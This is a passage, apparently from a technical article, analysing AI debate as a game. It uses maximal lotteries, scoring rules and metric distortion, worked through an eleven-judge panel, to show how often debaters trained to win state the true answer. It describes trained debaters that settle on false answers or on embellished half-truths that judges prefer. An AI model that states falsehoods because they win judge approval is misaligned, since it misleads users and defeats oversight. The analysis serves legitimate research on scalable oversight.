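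Next, we write the probabilities as fractions with the lowest common denominator d and multiply each equation by d. Every equation now has the form "numerator of b, plus an even number, equals d". If d were even, every numerator would be even too, and halving them all along with d would give a lower common denominator. So d is odd, and so is every numerator. Since 0 is even, no numerator is 0, which means p uses every answer in S. The numerators are odd and add up to the odd number d, so there is an odd number of them.

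A second equilibrium lottery could not use any answer outside S, because those answers lose to p on average. It would also have to break even against every answer in S, since p uses them all. It would then solve the same equations as p, and they have only one solution, so it would equal p.

The proof works for any odd payoffs between different answers, not only +1 and −1. With eleven judges who must choose, every majority margin is odd, so the proof also covers vote-share scoring. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1997), in *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games*, proved that odd whole-number payoffs always give a unique equilibrium. The equilibrium probabilities in the worked panel are 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9, and with H in the game they are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, all with odd numerators. An even numerator in lowest terms would indicate an arithmetic mistake.

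Brandl shows that when there is only one maximal lottery, it uses an odd number of answers even if the payoffs are not odd whole numbers. If it used an even number, setting one aside would leave a payoff table of odd size. Such a table always allows a small shift of probabilities that leaves the payoffs within it unchanged, and making that shift in the right direction leads to a second maximal lottery. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) extends the result to symmetric games that are not zero-sum, provided every smaller symmetric game inside them also has a single equilibrium.

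When two answers tie, there can be more than one maximal lottery. Suppose the judge in the last row of the original three-answer panel drops out. Among the remaining ten, T beats F by 7 to 3, F beats G by 8 to 2, and T and G tie. No answer beats T, so stating T every time is a maximal lottery. Stating T 60 per cent of the time and G 40 per cent is also maximal. Only an opponent who states F could beat this mixture, but F wins by 6 against G and loses by 4 against T, which averages to 0. Every mixture between these two lotteries is maximal as well. A solver would return only one of them, and depending on which, a developer might conclude that debaters will always state the truth or that they will do so only 60 per cent of the time.

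Using an odd number of judges who can't abstain avoids the problem. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, point out that when a group of voters has several maximal lotteries, adding any one voter leaves exactly one. Theorists who want a definite set of answers despite ties use the essential set. Anesi (2010), in *A New Old Solution for Weak Tournaments*, explains that this set contains every option used in the equilibrium that uses the most options. For the ten judges, the essential set is T and G.

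### From elections to debates

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras described maximal lotteries in a 1965 paper. Fishburn arrived at them independently and studied them in more detail in 1984. According to Brandl and colleagues, political scientists, economists, mathematicians and computer scientists rediscovered the idea or variants of it between 1992 and 2010.

The economists' version is closest to AI debate. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1993), in *The bipartisan set of a tournament game*, studied a contest between two parties. As Anesi describes it, each candidate picks a policy platform and cares only about holding office. The candidate whose platform a majority prefers gets +1 and the other gets −1. Replacing candidates with debaters, platforms with answers and voters with judges gives debate with majority-verdict scoring. "Bipartisan" refers to the two parties, not to agreement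 between them. The main difference from debate is that the candidates don't argue. The voters already have preferences, whereas the judges form theirs by listening to the debaters.

The names in this literature are confusing because authors do not all solve the same table. Kreweras and the economists reduced each margin to its sign (majority-verdict scoring) before looking for the equilibrium. Brandl and colleagues, like several others, keep the margins. Fishburn allowed any conversion of margins into payoffs that gives opposite margins opposite payoffs. This covers both approaches, as well as stranger ones such as cubing the margins. In the worked panel, cubing turns 3, 5 and 1 into 27, 125 and 1, which would raise the probability of T from 56 to 82 per cent.

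The confusion can lead to wrong answers. Electowiki's *Bipartisan set* quotes the economists' definition, which counts only who wins, not by how much, but then recommends finding the set from the table of margins. In the example with H, after the judge changes their mind, that method gives T, F and H, but the bipartisan set is T, F and G.

### Two conditions that single out the maximal lottery

Debaters reach for a maximal lottery because they want to win. That alone doesn't make it a good summary of what the judges think, and there are many other ways to turn rankings into probabilities. One is random dictatorship, which picks a judge at random and takes that judge's favourite answer. For the worked panel it gives T 5/11 and F and G 3/11 each. (Letting one randomly drawn judge decide a debate is different, because that judge only chooses between the two answers that the debaters have stated.)

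Brandl and colleagues proved that two conditions rule out every method except maximal lotteries. The first, population-consistency, requires that if two separate panels of voters would both choose the same lottery, the combined panel can choose it too. Maximal lotteries satisfy this condition because the panels' margins add, so a lottery with no negative column sum in either panel's table has none in the sum of the two tables.

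Majority-verdict scoring fails this condition, as a second panel of five judges shows. Two of them rank the answers T, G, F, two rank them F, T, G and one ranks them G, F, T. In this panel F beats T, T beats G and G beats F, which is the reverse of the first panel's cycle. Under majority-verdict scoring both panels give each answer 1/3. But among all sixteen judges, T beats both F and G by 9 to 7, so T is a Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. The merged result depends on the sizes of the majorities in each panel, which majority-verdict scoring ignores. Vote-share scoring produces no conflict here because the two panels choose different lotteries, with the second giving T 1/5, F 3/5 and G 1/5.

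The other condition, composition-consistency, applies when an answer such as F comes in several wordings that every judge ranks next to one another. It requires that the probabilities of T and G stay the same, and that the wordings divide F's 1/9 in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only answers. If there are two wordings and most judges prefer one, that wording gets the whole 1/9. If there are three and they form a cycle with equal margins, each gets 1/27. A debater therefore gains nothing by adding versions of a false answer, as long as no judge ranks another answer between them. Random dictatorship also leaves the probabilities of the other answers unchanged, but it divides the rest among the wordings according to how many judges rank each one first, which does not always satisfy the condition.

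Brandl and colleagues also proved that no rule meets both conditions if it uses lotteries only to break ties. Among rules that use lotteries more broadly, only the maximal lottery meets both, given some background requirements. These include that a rule should nearly always return a single lottery, and that small changes in the electorate should not change the outcome abruptly. Cubing the margins, which looked favourable to T, satisfies composition-consistency but not population-consistency.

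When judges differ only in taste, the theorem is a strong argument for vote-share scoring, because under that scoring the debaters' equilibrium is the only rule that handles both merged panels and reworded answers properly. The theorem is a weaker argument when the question is factual, because neither condition depends on which answer is true. If G were the correct answer instead, the lottery would be just as consistent and would give the correct answer a probability of 3/9.

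The original proof described an electorate by the fraction of voters who hold each ranking. Brandl and Brandt extend the result to panels with a fixed number of members, such as eleven. They also weaken the requirement that rules out jumps and allow probabilities that are not fractions of whole numbers. Their second theorem weakens the requirement about variants and only requires that adding them leave the probabilities of the other answers unchanged. It adds two requirements, that the rule allow any answer that loses to no other and that its choices can be described with fractions of whole numbers. Maximal lotteries are again the only rule that meets all the requirements.

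Brandl and Brandt also show how much the theorem depends on an unlimited supply of possible options. If only five options could ever exist, another rule would satisfy both conditions and sometimes add lotteries that are not maximal, though never far from maximal. Debaters that write their own answers come closer to meeting this assumption than a ballot with a fixed list of candidates does.

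## The true answer's share under a majority verdict

With majority-verdict scoring and the worked panel, debaters state the true answer a third of the time. No panel with a majority cycle at the top can do better than that. If T beats every other answer, debaters always state it. If even one false answer beats T, the probability of T is at most 1/3, and it may be zero. (As before, the number of judges is odd and each must choose, so no vote is tied. Until the last part of this section, T is the only true answer.)

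### Why no answer gets more than a third

Maimon (2025), in *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I*, proved this limit for variants of rock-paper-scissors with any number of moves. Let a be an answer that loses to at least one other answer, and let p be its equilibrium probability. The proof, slightly rearranged here, shows that p cannot exceed 1/3. This clearly holds if p is 0, so suppose p is positive.

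1. A debater who always states a against the equilibrium mixture averages 0, as with every answer the mixture uses. Wins and losses are therefore equally likely. Let w be the total probability of the answers that beat a. The answers that a beats must also have total probability w, and since everything adds up to 1, w = (1 − p)/2.
2. w is not 0. If it were, p would be 1, and an opponent could win every debate by stating an answer that beats a.
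3. Now suppose an opponent states only answers that beat a, in the same proportions as the equilibrium mixture. When the debater states a, the opponent wins, which contributes +p to the opponent's average. When the debater also states one of the answers that beat a, both sides are drawing from the same answers in the same proportions, so the payoffs cancel. When the debater states one of the answers that a beats, the worst that can happen to the opponent is to lose every time, which contributes −w.
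4. The opponent therefore averages at least p − w. Nobody can average more than 0 against an equilibrium mixture, so p is at most w. Since w = (1 − p)/2, this means 3p is at most 1.

Maimon states the result for games in which every option gets some probability. It extends to other games because deleting the options that nobody plays leaves the equilibrium among the others unchanged, as Thananopavarn showed.

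So if a question has one true answer and the panel has no Condorcet winner, at least two thirds of the probability falls on false answers. A user who takes the trained system's opening answer will get a false one at least two times out of three.

The true answer's share cannot fall between one third and certainty. In the worked panel, T loses to G by a single vote, and if one of the six judges in that majority changed sides, T's probability would jump from 1/3 to 1. Persuading a few more judges that T is better than F would not change it, because T already wins that vote. Developers can use this gap as a simple check. If debaters trained on majority verdicts settle on stating one answer 60 per cent of the time, they are not at the equilibrium of any odd panel.

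The limit depends on every win counting the same, regardless of its margin. With vote-share scoring, T's probability is 5/9 for the same eleven judges. The third step of the proof fails under this scoring because the opponent wins by only one vote when G meets T but loses by five when G meets F.

A language model can learn to split its answers evenly among three options. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) used a method based on maximal lotteries to train a model on cyclic preferences among three colours, and the model came to name each colour about 33 per cent of the time. The experiment involved no arguments and no true answer, so it shows only that training can produce the mixture.

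### What the true answer's share depends on

The first step of the proof can be turned round to give the probability of T whenever debaters use it at all:

p(T) = 1 − 2 × (total probability of the answers that beat T).

In the worked panel only G beats T, and G has probability 1/3, so p(T) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The formula also implies that if debaters use T, the answers that beat it have less than half the total probability. If debaters don't use T and the panel is odd, T loses on average against the equilibrium mixture, so the answers that beat it have more than half. With an odd panel, then, those answers never have exactly half.

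Since p(T) cannot exceed 1/3, the answers that beat T must together have at least 1/3 of the probability, however many of them there are.

As under vote-share scoring, T owes its share to the votes between false answers, and the third step of the proof shows how much. The opponent there uses only answers from the equilibrium mixture, and each of those averages 0 against it, so the opponent's average is exactly 0 and not merely at most 0. Let d be the average payoff when an answer that T beats meets an answer that beats T, with both drawn in their equilibrium proportions. Then p(T) = d × w, and substituting for w gives

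p(T) = d/(2 + d).

In the worked panel T beats only F, which always defeats G, so d is 1 and p(T) is 1/3. If the false answers that T beats win three quarters of their debates against the false answers that beat T, d is 1/2 and p(T) falls to 1/5. At five eighths, d is 1/4 and p(T) is 1/9. (One can't use this as a shortcut for solving the game, since d depends on the equilibrium proportions.)

These three values are the only ones possible when debaters use exactly three or five answers. Thananopavarn's classification of small games implies that debaters can use all five answers in only two ways. In one, each answer beats two others and loses to two, as in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, and each has probability 1/5. In the other, a cycle of three sits inside a larger cycle, and the probabilities are 1/3, 1/3, 1/9, 1/9 and 1/9.

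### A better-liked version of the truth

Suppose a debater offers a fourth answer, T', which names the right bug but adds a false detail that makes a better story, for example that a disgruntled employee planted the bug. The six judges who prefer G to T like the detail and rank T' just above T. The five who put T first recognise that the detail is false, but four of them still rank T' second, and one ranks it last.

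| Judges | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | T | T' | F | G |
| 1 | T | F | G | T' |
| 3 | F | G | T' | T |
| 2 | G | T' | T | F |
| 1 | G | F | T' | T |

T' beats both T and F by 6 votes to 5 and loses to G by 7 to 4. The other votes are unchanged, which gives these payoffs under majority-verdict scoring.

| | T | T' | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
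| **T'** | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| **F** | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| **G** | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

While debaters state T, F and G a third of the time each, anyone who discovers T' can gain an average of 1/3 per debate by stating it. In the new equilibrium, debaters state T', F and G a third of the time each and never state T. A debater who states T against that mixture beats F but loses to T' and G, averaging −1/3 per debate.

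Maimon describes a French children's game with this structure. It adds a well to rock, paper and scissors. The well beats rock and scissors, which fall in, and loses to paper, which covers it. Rock is then a pointless choice, because the well beats rock and everything rock beats.

T is still in the top cycle. T beats F, F beats G, G beats T' and T' beats T, so no smaller set of answers beats everything outside it. This is evidently a weak guarantee, since the top cycle can even contain an option that every voter ranks below the same alternative, as Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein point out in *Tournament Solutions*, a survey of methods for choosing from pairwise majorities.

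How bad this is depends on the question. If the user only wants to know which bug to fix, T' is nearly as useful as T, and on Kovařík and Carey's scale one could give it a deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. If the user is deciding whether to call the police, T' is worse than no answer. The debate was supposed to expose the false detail, and why six judges might still prefer T' after hearing the objection depends on what causes the cycle. The scoring rule also matters. With vote-share scoring, T would keep its 5/9 before this panel and T' would get nothing, as the next section explains.

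### Covered answers

T' covers T, which means it beats T and everything that T beats. A covered answer never gets any probability. If an equilibrium mixture used T, stating T against that mixture would average 0. Stating T' would do at least as well against every other answer and better against T itself, which T' beats and T only ties. Since the mixture sometimes produces T, T' would average more than 0, which no answer can do against an equilibrium mixture.

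Banks, Duggan and Le Breton (1998) make this argument in *Bounds for Mixed Strategy Equilibria and the Spatial Model of Elections*. Laffond and colleagues, and separately Fisher and Ryan, had already proved the result for majority votes with finitely many options and no ties. Banks and colleagues extended it to infinitely many options, including any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The finite texts that a language model could write form such a list, so the theorem holds even if nobody has fixed the answers in advance, provided that the game has an equilibrium.

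They also corrected a mistake in the political scientist Richard McKelvey's 1986 proof that two parties competing for votes would offer only uncovered policies. The proof assumed that nobody in equilibrium plays an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. But a player may do so if the opponent never makes the choices against which that option does worse. This cannot happen when T' covers T, because T' does better than T against T, and T is one of the answers the opponent is playing.

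Another way to check whether an answer is covered may be more natural for debate. An answer is uncovered if, for every rival, it either beats the rival or beats something that beats the rival. In the original panel, T loses to G, but it beats F, and F beats G, so T is uncovered. Once T' is added, T is covered, because it beats only F, and F loses to T'. Thananopavarn notes that the mathematician Stephen Maurer called uncovered options "king chickens", after the pecking order.

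An uncovered true answer isn't safe, however. Brandt and colleagues give an example with five options. Relabelled as a debate with one true answer T and four false ones, the votes come out like this:

| Answer | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| T | D, E | A, B |
| A | T, B, E | D |
| B | T, D | A, E |
| D | A, E | T, B |
| E | B | T, A, D |

T is uncovered because it beats D, which beats A, and it beats E, which beats B. But A covers E, so the debaters never state E in equilibrium. Without E, T beats nothing that beats B, and B covers T among the remaining four answers. The debaters therefore state A, B and D a third of the time each and never state T.

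Some answers that debaters never use can survive repeated deletion of covered answers. Thananopavarn reproduces a six-option game from Maurer in which no option is covered. Debaters before a panel with an odd number of judges always use an odd number of answers, so at least one of the six gets no probability. Brandt and colleagues report that if coin tosses decided every vote, a long list of answers would almost always contain no covered answer, although debaters would use only half the list on average. Checking whether a true answer is covered can therefore quickly show that it gets no probability, but showing that it gets some requires solving the game.

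Judges don't have to be irrational to produce these patterns. McGarvey proved in 1953 that a large enough panel can produce any pattern of pairwise winners even if every member has a consistent ranking. It is less clear how often these patterns occur. Brandt and colleagues say that real votes usually seem to have a Condorcet winner, but the options in those votes were not written by systems trained to find a winning answer.

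### Rewording a lie does not dilute the truth

Splitting a lie into many wordings does no more harm under majority-verdict scoring than under vote-share scoring, as long as the wordings all beat the same outside answers and lose to the same ones.

Thananopavarn proves this for any game in which a group of options replaces a single one. The group gets the probability that the single option had, and divides it as if its members were the only options in the game. If F has a hundred wordings that all beat G and lose to T, they share 1/3, and T and G keep 1/3 each. This is an equilibrium because no statement gives an opponent an advantage on average. Against T or G, it makes no difference which wording of F a debater uses, so the debater's average payoff is the same as before. Against one of the wordings, T and G contribute what they did against F, and the wordings together contribute at least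 0 because the debater mixes them in equilibrium proportions.

Under a majority verdict, wordings of an answer can be interchangeable even when judges do not place them next to each other in their rankings. One version of F might beat G by 8 votes to 3 and another by 6 to 5, and both count as wins. Under vote-share scoring, the two versions would get different scores.

The same rule explains why T lost its share. Both T and T' beat F and lose to G, so they are interchangeable in comparisons with the other answers. Together they get the third that T used to have, and T' takes all of it because it beats T. A single false variant close to the truth can therefore eliminate T, although adding more lies far from the truth does not reduce T's share.

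Rewording the truth doesn't help either. If T has ten equally true wordings that all lose to G, they share 1/3 between them. A vote for each judge's favourite would be worse, because T's lead of five first places to three would disappear if two of those five judges preferred a second wording.

### Cycles inside cycles

Suppose debaters find two embellished versions of the truth, U and V, instead of T'. Both beat F and lose to G, just as T does, while T beats U, U beats V and V beats T. The three then share the 1/3 equally, so T gets probability 1/9. If T splits into three versions that form a cycle, the fully true version gets 1/27.

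Maimon builds a family of games by nesting cycles in this way. With seven answers, the probabilities are 1/3, 1/3, 1/9, 1/9, 1/27, 1/27 and 1/27. With eleven, the smallest is 1/243, or about 0.4 per cent, and it approaches zero as the number of answers grows. The worked panel's eleven judges could produce any game in the family, because three or more judges are enough for a cycle among three versions of an answer, and each judge only has to rank those versions next to each other.

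The probabilities in these games have little to do with how many rivals an answer beats. In the game with eleven answers, G beats everything except F, and F beats only G. The other nine answers share 1/3 of the probability. If T is the strongest of those nine, it beats F and seven of the other eight, yet it gets only 1/9. F gets 1/3 entirely because it is the only answer that beats G.

For this reason, Brandt and colleagues warn against reading the probabilities as a measure of strength. If one always picked the answer with the highest probability, an answer could stop being picked because it had won an extra vote against a rival. The bipartisan set itself does not have this defect. If debaters give T some probability, and T then turns one of its defeats into a victory while all other votes stay the same, they will still give T some probability.

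### When several answers are true

Some questions have more than one true answer. If the server has three bugs that could each crash it, and the question is to name one of them, then the answers T1, T2 and T3 are all true. The limit of 1/3 applies to each answer separately, so their combined share can exceed 1/3.

If every true answer beats every false one, the true answers get all the probability, even if they form a cycle among themselves. Brandt and colleagues call a group that beats everything outside it a dominant set. Debaters stay inside this set because the equilibrium they would reach if they could state only true answers is also an equilibrium of the full game, which has only one. That mixture averages at least 0 against any true answer and always wins against a false one, so no answer beats it on average. A user might be told about a different bug each time, but it would always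 be a real one.

The condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose T1 beats T2, T2 beats T3 and T3 beats T1, and there is also one false answer, F.

| True answers that F beats | Probabilities | Total for true answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | T1, T2 and T3 get 1/3 each | 1 |
| T3 | T1, T2 and T3 get 1/3 each | 1 |
| T2 and T3 | T1, T3 and F get 1/3 each | 2/3 |
| T1, T2 and T3 | F gets 1 | 0 |

In the second row, F beats T3 but loses to the other two, so a debater who stated F would lose on average. In the third row, F covers T2, which beats only T3.

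With only two true answers and no Condorcet winner, each true answer gets at most 1/3 of the probability, so false answers get at least 1/3. The two true answers can reach 2/3 together only if they lose to different false answers. In the worked panel, T beats F and loses to G. If a second true answer does the same, the pair counts as two wordings of one answer and shares 1/3. If the second answer instead beats T and G and loses only to F, it covers G, since T is the only answer that G beats. G then gets zero probability, the two true answers and F get 1/3 each, and the probability of a true answer doubles to 2/3.

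## The true answer's share under vote-share scoring

When the size of each majority counts, the true answer, T, can get far more or far less than a third of the probability. In a three-answer cycle, T's share is the margin between F and G divided by the sum of all three margins, which is 5/9 for the worked panel.

### How far the share can range

T's share is close to 1 when the margin between F and G is much larger than the other two margins, and close to 0 when that margin is much smaller. The number of judges limits how close the share can get to either extreme. A judge with a consistent ranking agrees with one or two of the three majorities in a cycle, because agreeing with all three or none would make the judge's preferences cyclic. Each judge therefore adds at most 1 to the sum of the margins, so the sum is at most 11 with eleven judges. Every margin is odd and at least 1, so T's share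 is between 1/11 and 9/11. With 101 judges, the range is 1/101 to 99/101.

*An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 2018) gives an example with 100 voters that comes close to both ends of the range.

| Answer | Wins | Loses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 52 to 48 against A | 49 to 51 against B | 94% |
| B | 51 to 49 against C | 3 to 97 against A | 4% |
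| A | 97 to 3 against B | 48 to 52 against C | 2% |

They use it to criticise majority-verdict scoring, which would give B a third of the probability even though 97 of the 100 voters prefer A to B. Vote-share scoring cuts B to 4 per cent but gives A only 2 per cent. Debaters before this panel almost always state the true answer if it is C, but only one time in fifty if it is A.

In simulated elections, the same researchers found that vote-share lotteries were considerably less random on average than majority-verdict lotteries. In debate, less randomness means more probability on one answer, which helps only if that answer is true.

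### The truth's place in the cycle

In the worked panel, whichever answer is in T's position gets 5/9. If F had been the true answer and every vote had stayed the same, the truth would have got 1/9, despite winning the most lopsided contest on the panel, 8 to 3 against G. If G had been the true answer, the truth would have got 3/9. The three shares add up to 1, so someone who knew the votes but had no idea which answer was true would expect the truth to get 1/3 on average, the same share it gets under a majority verdict.

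One reason to hope for a larger share for T is that competent judges might make their one mistake, preferring G to T, by the narrowest of the three margins. F then gets the smallest share, and T and G divide the rest in the ratio of F's margin over G to T's margin over F, which is 5 to 3 in the worked panel. But T's margin over F could as easily have been the larger of the two, and then G would have got a larger share than T. T needs a big majority for F over G, and being good at recognising the truth doesn't help a judge choose between two false answers.

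The debaters state T, the true answer, only if F is available. If they had only T and G to choose from, G would win by 6 to 5 and both would always state G. Adding F, a false answer, raises the probability of the true answer from 0 to 5/9. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) calls a voting rule regular if adding an option never increases the probability of an existing one. It shows with three voters that maximal lotteries are not regular, since a third option can raise another's probability from 0 to 1/3. Random dictatorship is regular, because a new option can only take first places away from the others.

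### When better judging hurts the truth

The judge in the last row of the original panel ranks the answers G, F, T. Suppose a good argument persuades this judge that T is better than F, so that the ranking becomes G, T, F. T now beats F by 8 to 3 instead of 7 to 4, and no other vote changes. T's share falls from 5/9 to 5/11.

T's share falls because the debaters must protect themselves against an opponent who always states T. T's win over F has grown, so that opponent would now gain an average of 2/9 per debate against the old mixture. Only G beats T, so the debaters must state G more often, and its share rises from 3/9 to 5/11. T and F both lose probability to G, but T is still five times as likely as F.

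According to the reference article *Maximal lotteries*, an option's probability can fall when a voter moves it up, but its probability relative to the option it overtook cannot. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* states the usual requirement that a winning option should keep winning if some voters move it up and nothing else changes. Brandl and colleagues note that Jean-François Laslier used this requirement to characterise the set of answers that debaters use, so that set meets it. Moving T up can therefore shrink its share but can't remove it from the mixture.

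Further improvements in judging can remove it if they also change the vote between F and G. Suppose the three judges who rank F first realise, one after another, that F is the worst answer, and change their ranking to G, T, F. The first row of the table below is the original panel, and the second is the panel after this change.

| Judges who rank F last | T against F | F against G | G against T | Share of T | Share of F | Share of G |
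|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 to 4 | 8 to 3 | 6 to 5 | 5/9 | 1/9 | 3/9 |
| 3 | 8 to 3 | 8 to 3 | 6 to 5 | 5/11 | 1/11 | 5/11 |
| 4 | 9 to 2 | 7 to 4 | 6 to 5 | 3/11 | 1/11 | 7/11 |
| 5 | 10 to 1 | 6 to 5 | 6 to 5 | 1/11 | 1/11 | 9/11 |
| 6 | 11 to 0 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No judge becomes less favourable to T at any step, and by the end all eleven prefer T to F, yet the debaters have stopped stating T. Only F could beat G, so once enough judges see through F, G wins every contest. Under a majority verdict, T's share also ends at 0, but it stays at 1/3 until the last row.

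### Why only the lost vote is worth repairing

The panel's majority for T over F is right, its majority for G over T is wrong, and its majority for F over G is neither, because both answers are false. A developer who wants debaters to state the truth should try to reverse the majority for G over T. G leads T by a single vote, so if one judge moves T above G, T's share rises from 5/9 to 1.

On a larger panel, the majority that wrongly prefers G to T may be too big for one judge to overturn, and T's share rises only slowly until enough judges switch. Suppose that among 101 judges T beats F by 31 votes, F beats G by 51 and G beats T by 11. T's share is 51/93, or 55 per cent. Persuading five judges that T is better than G cuts G's lead to one vote but raises T's share only to 61 per cent. Persuading a sixth raises it to 100 per cent. While the cycle lasts, reducing T's loss to G by two votes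 raises T's share by about as much as increasing its win over F by two votes lowers it.

T's share also grows if more judges prefer F to G. T would get 7/11 if the judge who ranks the answers G, F, T switched to F, G, T. But that judge would still rank a false answer first, and any developer who trained judges to make this switch would be relying on the direction the cycle happens to run.

### The embellished answer again

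Under a majority verdict, T', the right bug with a false detail added, takes all of T's probability. The margins are less kind to it. T' beats T and F by 1 each and loses to G by 3. Against the mixture of 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9, a debater who always states T' averages

(5 × 1 + 1 × 1 − 3 × 3)/9 = −1/3.

T therefore keeps its 5/9 share and T' gets none. Both lose to G, T by one vote and T' by three, but this difference does not affect a majority verdict.

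The effect is stronger when the embellishment does worse. On a different panel, T beats G by 5, G beats F by 3 and F beats T by 1. The embellishment T' beats T and G by 1 each but loses to F by 5. T's share of the equilibrium is 3/9, and a debater who tried T' would lose by an average of 21/9.

On the first panel, though, one judge can reverse the result. The judge who ranks T' last, below G, might reasonably decide that the right bug with a false detail is better than the wrong bug, and rank them T, F, T', G. T' then loses to G by only one vote, and a debater gains by stating it. In the new equilibrium, T' has a share of 5/7, F and G have 1/7 each, and T has none.

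The two scoring rules can produce mixtures with no answer in common. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker cite an example of this by Bhaskar Dutta and Jean-François Laslier. But they found only a handful of such cases in millions of simulated elections, and the two mixtures nearly always used the same options.

### What the lottery guarantees

A randomly chosen judge will prefer an answer drawn from the maximal lottery to any fixed answer at least half the time, if drawing the fixed answer itself counts as half a win. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, describe this as a randomised version of being a Condorcet winner.

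In the worked panel, any fixed answer, including the true answer T, gets an expected vote share of exactly one half against the lottery. A random judge is therefore as likely to prefer the lottery's answer to the truth as the reverse.

Cai, Frank and colleagues use the related property that if two answers are drawn from a maximal lottery and a random judge picks the better one, the winner has the same probabilities as a single draw. In the worked panel, each debater opens with T with probability 5/9, and T wins the debate with the same probability. Taking the winning answer is therefore no more likely to yield T than taking either debater's opening answer.

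A majority verdict from the whole panel would make things worse. If debaters trained with vote-share scoring appeared before all eleven judges, T would win whenever both debaters stated T or one stated T and the other F, which happens in 35/81 of debates, or 43 per cent. G would win 48 per cent of debates, because the full panel always chooses G over T.

Brandl, Brandt and Stricker prove that vote-share scoring is also efficient, meaning that no other lottery is at least as good for every judge and better for some. Here a judge prefers whichever lottery is likelier to produce the option that the judge ranks higher. Majority-verdict scoring can fail even a weaker version of this test. In their example with five judges and nine options, it gives every option a probability of 1/9, but all five judges would prefer to move the probability of three of the options to three others. They found no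 such failure in their simulations, so this is a small point in favour of vote share.

### How far the lottery can be from the best answer

The guarantees so far depend on how many judges prefer one answer to another, not on how strongly they prefer it. Metric distortion accounts for the strength of their preferences without asking them to report it.

In one model of voting, judges and answers have positions in some space, and each judge ranks the answers from nearest to farthest. A voting rule uses the rankings but not the distances, so it may not pick the answer with the smallest average distance from the judges. The rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the expected average distance of the answer it picks to the smallest average distance of any answer, over all rankings and all positions that fit them.

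When one judge prefers answer a and another prefers b, their rankings don't determine which answer has the smaller total distance from the judges. If the first judge is exactly at a and the second is halfway between the answers, b's total distance is three times a's. If the second judge is exactly at b and the first is halfway, a's total distance is three times b's. The rankings are the same in both cases, so choosing either answer with certainty risks three times the minimum total distance. A coin toss gives twice the minimum on average in either case.

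A majority winner's total distance from the judges is never more than three times that of the answer it beats. Ghasemi and colleagues give a short proof. Let a beat b, and let D be the distance between them.

1. A judge who prefers a is at least D/2 away from b, since otherwise b would be nearer than a.
2. At least half the judges prefer a, so the average distance to b is at least D/4.
3. Only judges who prefer b are farther from a than from b, and none of them by more than D. They are at most half the panel, so the cost of a exceeds the cost of b by at most D/2.
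4. D/2 is at most twice the cost of b, so a costs at most three times as much as b.

A Condorcet winner therefore has distortion of at most 3. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) proved that the maximal lottery has the same bound when there is a cycle. Earlier work had shown that no rule that uses only pairwise votes can do better.

*Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye 2026) describes a family of elections in which the lottery's distortion comes arbitrarily close to 3. A simpler case shows why. Suppose 49 per cent of the judges are exactly at one answer, and the other 51 per cent are halfway between it and a rival that they very slightly prefer. The rival wins every debate, although its total distance from the judges is 2.9 times that of the first answer.

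The factor of 3 applies to the lottery's average, but a user gets a single answer, which may be worse than average. In the worked panel, every answer is uncovered, and Charikar and colleagues report a bound of 5 for any uncovered answer. Vote-share debaters can also use covered answers, however, as they do with T in the panel that includes T'. For those, *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a weaker bound of 4 + √17 (about 8.1) times the minimum cost, which holds for any answer that gets positive probability in a maximal lottery.

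### Rules that do better than the maximal lottery

The maximal lottery does badly only when nearly half the judges are clustered tightly around the best answer, as in the 49 and 51 per cent case. Charikar and colleagues therefore mixed the lottery with a rule that takes a random voter's favourite from a list of reasonably strong candidates. That rule does well in those cases. The mixture has distortion of at most 2.753.

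This bound stood for more than three years. In August 2026, Ye lowered it to 2.5 with a simpler mixture, and Frank (2026) independently did the same in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*. Half the probability comes from the maximal lottery and half from a veto process. Each answer starts with a score equal to its share of first places. All the judges then steadily reduce scores at the same time, each taking points from their least favorite answer that still has any, until no points remain. An answer's probability in the veto half is proportional to its average score over the whole process. Ye also proved that changing the proportions of the mixture, or the weight given to different moments of the veto process, can't improve on 2.5.

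The next improvements changed the game instead of mixing rules. In a stable k-lottery, one player draws k answers, the other names one, and a random voter picks a favourite from all these answers. With k = 1 this is the maximal lottery. Cai, Frank and colleagues proved that the distortion is 7/3 with k = 2. This second lottery is also an equilibrium for three debaters who each state one answer before a randomly chosen judge, so a three-sided debate could produce it.

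Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, made the number of draws random, choosing among 1, 2, 9 and 10. Cai, Frank and colleagues lowered the distortion bound to 2.1248 with a more flexible version of the game. No rule that uses only rankings can achieve distortion below 2.1126, so little room for improvement remains. Shah obtained all the proofs with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cai, Frank and colleagues credit that model and GPT-6 Astra with the main ideas of their analysis.

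Applying some of these rules to the worked panel gives the following probabilities.

| Rule | Distortion | T | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 3 | 45% | 27% | 27% |
| Maximal lottery | 3 | 56% | 11% | 33% |
| Half maximal lottery, half veto | 2.5 | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Stable 2-lottery | 2.33 | 51% | 19% | 30% |

The two rules with better guarantees give T slightly less than the maximal lottery does. If F were the true answer, they would give the truth nearly twice as much as the maximal lottery would. Neither fact is much of a reason to prefer or reject them, because those guarantees concern only distance from the judges.

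### Why nearness to the judges is not truth

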